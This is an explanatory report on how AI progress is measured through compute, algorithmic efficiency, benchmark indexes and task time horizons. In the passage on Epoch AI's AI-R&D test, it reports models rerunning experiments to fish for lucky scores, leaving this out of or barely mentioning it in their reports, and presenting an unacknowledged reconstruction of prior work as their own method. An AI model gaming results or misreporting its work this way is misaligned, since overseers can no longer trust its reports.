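A developer runs many experiments before a model's final training run. Training compute excludes the computation used for these experiments, which is called research compute. Outsiders know little about how developers divide their budgets. Epoch AI uses leaked projections of Anthropic's 2025 costs, which put $4.1 billion of a $9.7 billion total into computation for research and training, and $2.7 billion into running models for customers. The figures do not separate experiments from final runs. Outsiders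 know even less about Google DeepMind, because Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Researchers are also hard to count. Epoch AI's staff figures imply that OpenAI has grown about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic about threefold, but these figures cover all employees, not only researchers. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI's count includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff, and that companies differ in how much work they send to outside firms. Epoch AI also found that, in a year, the share of open positions in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Job advertisements do not show how many people a company hires, but a developer could double its staff without doubling its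 research effort.

AI systems now do some of the research work. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs largely on their own) has recently doubled about every month, measured by what customers would pay for the same use. A count of researchers leaves out this work, and adding it is difficult because nobody has established how many hours of a researcher's time a dollar of agent use replaces.

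### When prices rise

Spending is a good measure of computation only if the price of computation changes slowly or in a known way. In recent years the price has fallen, so computation has grown faster than spending. The largest technology companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year.

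Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but in 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. Suppose a developer triples its budget, as OpenAI planned to do. It can rent 4.3 times as much computation (3/0.7) if prices fall by 30%, but only 2.3 times as much (3/1.3) if they rise by 30%. Someone who assumed the usual fall would therefore overestimate the computation by a factor of almost two. The true error is probably smaller, because a developer with a long-term contract may still pay the old price.

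Higher component prices have a similar effect on companies that buy their hardware. If memory makes up a quarter of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs 25% more but does no more arithmetic.

The remedy is to count physical quantities instead. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From the efficiency of the chips OpenAI probably used, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million over those two years, or about fourfold a year. But arithmetic speed measures only part of what a chip can do. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

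### Waste and secrecy

One objection to measuring resources is that the total includes waste. Money spent on a failed experiment or an empty data centre counts as much as money spent on a successful model. Computation can also go into a system with very narrow abilities. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into simulated games, and the resulting program could only play Go.

Waste distorts a growth rate only if its share of spending changes. If a fifth of spending is wasted every year, useful spending grows as fast as total spending, but if the useful share falls from 80% to 60% while total spending doubles, useful spending grows by only 50%. The useful share could well fall like this during an investment boom. That would distort capital spending as a measure more than training compute, because idle chips perform no operations, though training compute still includes runs that produce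 disappointing models.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for training compute. Epoch AI says it has little data on the compute used to train closed models, which their developers keep private, if they were released after early 2025. Its estimate of fivefold yearly growth is therefore weaker evidence about the newest models than about older ones. Developers' total resources, however, have in some ways become easier to see. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as showing about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute.

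Information about companies and data centres can replace only part of what developers no longer disclose. It shows how much computation a developer could use, but not how much went into a particular model. Assuming that a data centre's builder is also its user can credit the computation to the wrong developer. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built.

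### More effort, smaller returns

Research effort can also grow while each unit of it achieves less. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb study this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2018). They treat progress as a product:

rate of improvement = research effort × research productivity.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year, but the research effort behind each doubling became more than 18 times as large as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of almost 7% a year. Measuring progress by the number of chip researchers would have shown a huge acceleration, although chips were improving at the same rate as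 before.

If research effort had stayed at its early-1970s level and productivity had fallen just as much, improvement would have slowed to about 2% a year. Productivity might have fallen less, though, because researchers would have used up fewer of the easier ideas. Even so, chip makers could maintain Moore's law only by spending more and more on research, and this can't be seen from transistor counts alone.

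Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* similarly argues that the 3.4-month doubling of training compute could equally well mean that very capable AI will come later than expected. Many people had taken it as a sign that such AI would come sooner. Suppose observers know how much AI has improved, and believe that compute doubled every two years. If it really doubled every 3.4 months, the same improvement took seven times as many doublings, so each doubling achieved a seventh of what they thought. The faster compute grows, the sooner further growth also becomes too expensive. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon and the results by then to be disappointing.

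He was right that compute could not keep growing so fast. But results since then have hardly been disappointing, as the perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad show. His argument holds only if observers judged AI's abilities correctly at the start and algorithms do not improve enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

The present growth may not last much longer either. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware every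 year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

### How much computation would be enough

Garfinkel thinks growth in compute could be good evidence that human-level AI is near, but that the argument needs three steps. The first is to estimate how much computation human-level AI requires, using evidence other than recent progress. The second is to show that developers will reach that amount before growth slows. The third is to show that this amount would be nearly enough to quickly train systems that can do a large part of what people do. He doubts anyone can make all three steps convincing. Even a convincing argument might only move the expected date from ten years away to five.

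Carey offers several candidates for the required amount. One is the computation needed to simulate a brain for the first 18 years of life. Another replaces the 18 years with about 300, the time a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played before it surpassed the best people, at an hour each. For both, his central estimate of the brain is 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, because it assumes a detailed simulation of every neuron. The last candidate is a simulation of the evolution of nervous systems. Converted to FLOP, the amounts are as follows:

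| Carey's comparison | Training FLOP | Compared with the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, Moravec's low estimate | 2 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero passed it in 2017 |
| 18 years of a brain, central estimate | 6 × 10^26 | Grok 4 almost reached it in 2025 |
| 300 years of a brain, central estimate | 9 × 10^27 | 18 times Grok 4 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^41 or more | At least 10^14 times Grok 4 |

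Carey reasoned that an AI with 18 years' worth of brain computation should be able to learn roughly what an 18-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Grok 4 had nearly that much computation and still could not do everything an 18-year-old can. The same was true of PaLM under a lower estimate of the brain's computation. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass the 300-year mark in 2027. Carey guessed that human-level AI could arrive before or after that point. It could take longer because learning everything a person knows should require more examples than learning Go, or arrive sooner because an AI could start from existing human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

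## Algorithms: counting breakthroughs and measuring efficiency

Hardware and spending determine how much computation developers have, but results also depend on how well they use it. Some people track progress in algorithms by counting breakthroughs and asking how many more the field needs. Others measure how much less computation the same result takes each year. Counting breakthroughs appeals mostly to people who think human-level AI depends on a few new ideas, and is of little use to anyone who thinks progress comes from many small improvements.

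### A few insights or many small steps

John McCarthy was counting breakthroughs when he joked about how many Einsteins AI still needed. More recent counts usually list missing abilities, such as reliability and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends). People who count this way argue that present systems fail in ways that more computation has not fixed, that each kind of failure reflects a missing idea, and that progress will be quick once someone finds that idea. History gives this view some support, since nearly all of today's language models use the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

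Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended a strong version of this view in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued partly from evolution. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same design, and evolution had only a few million years to change it. A few changes therefore probably account for the enormous difference in the two species' abilities. An AI project might likewise be only a few insights short of human level, and a team that found them could quickly overtake everybody else.

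Hanson answered that ability comes mainly from content, meaning a large stock of knowledge and specialised skills, and that the overall design matters much less. He pointed out that most gains from innovation in the wider economy come from many small improvements, and that large ones are rare. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many teams borrowing from each other and none far ahead. He even praised Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because it focused on content.

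Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted very well what happened next. Cyc's hand-written facts never produced a generally capable system, while a fairly simple design trained on enough text did. But that text supplied the content Hanson thought essential, and competing companies have mostly stayed within months of each other, which fits his view better than Yudkowsky's.

### Waiting for the last breakthrough

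Suppose the field has made five breakthroughs in ten years and needs three more. If breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate of λ a year, the wait for *n* of them has a mean of *n*/λ and a standard deviation of √*n*/λ. Here λ is 5/10 = 0.5, so

mean wait = 3/0.5 = 6 years,

standard deviation = √3/0.5 ≈ 3.5 years.

The chance that all three arrive within three years is about 19%, and the chance that they take more than twelve is about 6%. This forecast depends on the five and the three, which are both matters of judgment, and other judges could defend quite different numbers.

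| Breakthroughs in ten years | Still needed | Mean wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 3 | 15 years | 8.7 years |
| 20 | 3 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 20 | 12 | 6 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 10 | 20 years | 6.3 years |

Counting only the Transformer and the training of reasoning models as breakthroughs gives a mean wait of 15 years, while counting twenty advances gives a year and a half. The shorter estimate is probably wrong, because a looser standard should also lengthen the list of missing breakthroughs. If both counts rise fourfold, the mean wait stays at six years and only the spread shrinks. With 500 small steps completed and 300 remaining, the standard deviation falls to about four months. Many small steps, as in Hanson's view, would therefore make the timing fairly predictable if anyone knew how many steps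 there were.

Past and future breakthroughs are hard to count by the same standard. Past breakthroughs have names and dates, but those still needed are listed as broad problems, such as continual learning, which might take one idea or several to solve. Researchers also tend to recognise a breakthrough only afterwards. "Attention Is All You Need", for example, presented the Transformer mainly as a better method for machine translation.

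The largest source of uncertainty is the number of breakthroughs remaining. If it is equally likely to be one, three or ten, the mean wait is 9.3 years with a standard deviation of 8.8, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from not knowing the number. The record of past breakthroughs does little to narrow this number, since a field that has made five could have one left or twenty. Five events are also too few to estimate the rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.17 a year, which puts the mean wait for three more breakthroughs between 2.6 and 18 years.

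### Whether AI can make the discoveries

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which would be wrong if AI systems began to make breakthroughs themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether they can. Epoch AI chose a recent training method invented by people, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to running the experiments and analysing the results.

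Neither model's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%. It also seems to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as an attempt "to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report gave this practice only a brief mention, and Sol's did not disclose it at all.

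Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even when given the paper's text, Fable 5 did not match the original result. The models therefore had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one fairly specialised invention, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar verdict from two case studies. It points out that earlier, more encouraging tests used narrow tasks with easily checked results.

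AI could still speed up discovery by helping human researchers. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

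METR measured how fast scores rose on tasks with clear answers. Faster coding and experiments could raise those scores without helping researchers find a missing idea any sooner, so a doubled pace may not mean twice as many breakthroughs. If it did, the six-year wait would fall to three years.

### Early measurements of efficiency

Measuring efficiency avoids the question of what counts as a breakthrough. If an old method needed *C*₀ FLOP to reach a certain performance and a new one needs *C*₁, algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of *C*₀/*C*₁. Over *T* years, that is an average yearly factor of (*C*₀/*C*₁)^(1/*T*).

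*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), one of the first broad surveys, looked beyond AI. It covered logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Where she could, Grace subtracted an estimate of faster hardware's contribution from the total improvement. The logic puzzles needed no subtraction because competitions had run the programs on fixed hardware, and performance there rose 5% to 15% a year. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. Some programs for planning problems doubled in speed every year, but those problems had attracted attention because progress on them was fast.

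Across the six areas, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms produced between a third and half of the total. Most improvements were small, and overall progress was fairly smooth from year to year. Her machine-learning data end just as deep learning was taking off, and percentage accuracy is hard to convert into efficiency, so her figures are better evidence about algorithms in general than about modern AI.

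In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the efficiency of AI algorithms directly. They used AlexNet's image-recognition accuracy as a fixed target and, for each date, looked for the network that reached it with the least training compute. They did this mostly by training public versions of published designs.

| Network | Date | Reduction in compute since AlexNet | Reduction since the previous row |
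|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains as a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Some tasks improved faster over shorter periods. In 2017, the Transformer beat a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. OpenAI took only three months to surpass its own program for Dota 2, a team video game, with a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that gain would exceed a factor of 600, which is implausible as a lasting trend.

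Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their measure starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the progress made by inventing it. A method that makes something possible for the first time may reduce the compute needed from an infeasible amount to a large but feasible one, but there is no earlier successful method to compare it with. They thought such firsts generally accounted for more conceptual progress than later efficiency gains. An efficiency trend can therefore leave out the events that a breakthrough count is meant to record.

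### Language models

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models. They gathered more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests, from models published between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted a formula in which the prediction error falls as models grow, as they train on more text and as time passes, with time standing in for better methods. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore rose roughly threefold a year, with a range of about two- to fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

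In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho lists a recalculation with newer data that leaves the central estimate at threefold but widens the 95% interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho reports a colleague's argument that correcting this assumption could make the true growth as much as nine times slower.

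*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes another approach, using a single capability score drawn from many tests. It models a model's score *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Leading models from different years differ in both compute and methods, so they cannot show *k* by themselves. Ho and his co-authors instead took *k* from three families of LLaMA models from Meta. Within each family, the models share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With *k* fixed, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, and the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

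e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year.

This approach separates compute from methods more cleanly, but the estimate depends on three families of four models each. It is fourfold a year using LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

### How lumpy the gains have been

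These measurements are also relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In the AlexNet series, GoogLeNet contributed 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came in four smaller steps. For language models, the gains look far more concentrated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations experimentally and extrapolated the results to 2023 levels of compute. Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else combined added a factor of 2.6. The Transformer therefore accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, though the experiments were much smaller than the training runs this figure describes.

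Reasoning models may be another large step. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that, at least on some benchmarks, they improved on earlier models as much as the Transformer had.

Progress looks much more gradual in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters that reduced training time by 21%, among the contest's deep contributions. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that in a version of the contest with a larger model, the vast majority of records beat the previous one by a modest factor. He estimates that training efficiency for models of this type has improved about thirtyfold since 2019, which would take about fifteen improvements the size of Muon. But the contest fixes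 the model's size and training text, which excludes some of the largest changes a developer could make.

How lumpy progress looks also depends on how finely one divides it. The Transformer combined attention, shortcut connections between layers and a method of keeping signals at a steady size, all already published by other researchers. Someone who follows Hanson could call it one more recombination of existing parts, but no earlier combination had worked nearly as well, and a forecaster in 2016 who extended the trend for LSTMs would not have predicted it. In language modelling, at least, the evidence favours a few large steps with many small ones between them.

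### The newest estimates

In February 2026 Ho gave Epoch AI a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. He described the evidence as pretty shoddy and said his guess might change from day to day.

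Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found slower progress. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of those periods are just over a year and a half apart, so the compute needed fell about 3.5-fold a year. This estimate excludes techniques that particular companies keep to themselves.

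At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. It fits a line at each level and averages the slopes with subjective weights. At the low end, Gundlach estimates 1.6× per year from the speedrun and earlier small models.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
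|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Score combining many benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, improvements shared by all developers | 3.5× |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches each capability level | 60× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training compute, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) |
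| Gundlach | Small language models, with size and data fixed | 1.6× |

The fivefold yearly growth of training compute falls inside this range, so the estimates do not show whether methods or computation are improving faster. The uncertainty also matters for forecasts of how AI will affect AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI without extra chips or people. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result more than any other input. The acceleration occurs in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

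### What counts as the same result

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition, because "a fixed level of performance" doesn't specify which level. Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that the halving time in one image recognition study varied by about a factor of ten depending on the chosen accuracy. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy and found a halving time of 16 months, whereas Pilz and colleagues give nine months for a higher accuracy on the same images. A statistical model can average over all the levels, but the estimate then depends on the formula used.

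The choice of task also matters. When Mertens and colleagues repeat their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the factor of 7.5 becomes 11. The results depend even more on which models are compared. In their data, the least compute any major developer used to reach a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Small developers' record-breaking models may owe much of their efficiency to specialised training or luck, so tracking only the record-holders will tend to produce high estimates of the rate of progress.

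Ho also notes that people often confuse how little compute today's methods need to match an old result with how much compute old methods would need to match today's results. The two quantities can differ greatly, partly because some methods help large training runs more than small ones, as *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains. MIRI's sixtyfold figure measures the first quantity, so it is more relevant to how soon a small company could copy a leading model than to how soon anyone will build a better one.

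### Better data

A tenfold yearly gain would mean that DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, used compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two designs are not that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, on which developers spend billions of dollars.

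Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Training it required BERT, however, so the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. The usual accounting leaves out BERT's compute, which makes DistilBERT look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Distillation makes existing abilities available more widely and with less compute, but it doesn't show how to reach new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because compute from outside a model's final training run could distort the relationship between that run's compute and the model's capability.

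Gundlach tries to separate the contribution of data for models like GPT-2. Including better data raises his estimated efficiency gain from 30-fold to about 300-fold, or from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. He doubts that the text itself improved that much, because GPT-2's developers probably trained on the same text about ten times, and using more text fewer times would have saved a lot of compute. He also warns that the improved text may suit the test he used. Data chosen to resemble a benchmark raises the score more than it raises ability, so an efficiency estimate based on that benchmark would overstate progress.

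### Compute at run time

Reasoning models pose a different problem because they get better results partly by doing more computation for each answer. Ho's list of estimates includes a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency for early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. That figure does not account for the extra computation needed to run them.

Suppose an ordinary model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^14 to answer a question, while a reasoning model reaches the same score with a tenth of the training and ten times as much computation per answer. After *n* questions, the totals are

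10^25 + 10^14 *n* and 10^24 + 10^15 *n*.

The reasoning model uses less compute in total until *n* reaches ten billion, and more after that. A laboratory that wants to solve a few thousand hard problems needs almost ten times less compute with the new method. A company with a popular chatbot quickly passes ten billion questions and ends up using more. Whether the method is more efficient therefore depends on how much people use it, and measures based only on training compute don't account for that.

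*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models instead. The price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, although the price of running the leading models has risen over the same period. To isolate the effect of better methods, the study uses only open models, where competition leaves less room for changes in profit margins, and adjusts for the falling price of hardware. This leaves a decline of about threefold a year.

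## Capability: benchmark indexes and the length of tasks AI can do

Hardware, money and algorithms matter only because they help models do more, so many researchers measure what models can do. Test results reflect every source of progress at once, including better data and extra computation at run time, and wasted spending does not raise them. Outsiders can also test a model when its developer keeps its methods secret. They do not know how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-5, but they can give it the same questions as any other model. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's capability index. Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, scores 146.

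A test can track progress only while better models score higher on it, and for most tests this stops being true within one to three years.

### How benchmarks wear out

In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, so no later model could beat it by more than eight percentage points. The same model scored only 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, which left far more room to measure improvement. GPT-5 scored 87% on it in August 2025.

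A benchmark has reached saturation when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures how far this has gone for 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is

*S* = e^(−*R*²),

where *R* is a normalised measure of how far apart the five best models' scores are. If the five scores are equal, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, values from 0.7 to 0.9 count as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high group.

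A benchmark's age explains little of this saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the difference is not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore stop separating the best models within two years of release. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, probably because a longer test has less random error and can detect smaller differences.

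The count may overstate the problem. Five models can also score close together because they are about equally good, which is quite likely when competing companies stay within months of each other. A benchmark that cannot rank the leaders can still separate them from much weaker models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One response to saturation is to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, so that newer ones can still distinguish between models when older ones no longer do. The ECI starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the table is empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible ones. Averaging each row would be misleading, since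 a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks could average higher than a strong one tested only on hard benchmarks.

The method instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, using the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The slope is high when the questions are all about equally hard and low when they range from easy to hard. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(0), or 50%.

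Suppose a benchmark has α = 1, and model A scores 88% on it while model B scores 27%. Since σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−1) = 0.27, A's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and B's is 1 unit below it. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

Suppose A also takes a harder benchmark, again with α = 1, and scores 50%. That benchmark's difficulty must equal A's capability, so it is 2 units harder than the first. If a new model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 88%, it is 2 units above A and 5 units above B, even though B and C have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the first benchmark. Linking benchmarks through shared models in this way lets the index compare models from different years.

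A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every *C* and *D* at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. A new benchmark result for one model can therefore slightly change the capability estimates for other models. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

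The scores in the table cannot fix the scale by themselves. Adding 10 to every *C* and every *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For any other model,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*ₛ)/(*C*₅ − *C*ₛ),

where *C*ₛ and *C*₅ are the capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

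In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals roughly 24 points of ECI. The gap of 3 units between models A and B would be about 71 points, much larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But if the benchmark's slope were 4 instead of 1, the same scores of 88% and 27% would put A and B only 0.75 units apart, or about 18 points. The slopes therefore matter as much as the scores, and they are hard to estimate for a benchmark with few results. Difficulty is also hard to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Ho and his co-authors think their method probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

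Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Newer versions of the first two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places. A score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. GPT-6 Astra's is 16 points above GPT-5's, which is four-fifths of the gap between the two reference models, released almost fourteen months apart. This comparison doesn't establish whether 16 points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as 16 points lower down.

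### Measuring tasks by human working time

An ECI score ranks models but does not describe the work they can do. METR expresses capability in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. It is not the time the model itself spends on the task, which is usually several times shorter.

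*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing stock-trading strategies by rewriting part of it for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

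METR got most of these times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they could. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. The study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.

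Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula as

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β shows how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. Groups of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, get less weight per task so that they do not dominate. The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises, which is only roughly true, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows.

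### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Since σ(*x*) equals 0.8 when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4,

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is a tenth.

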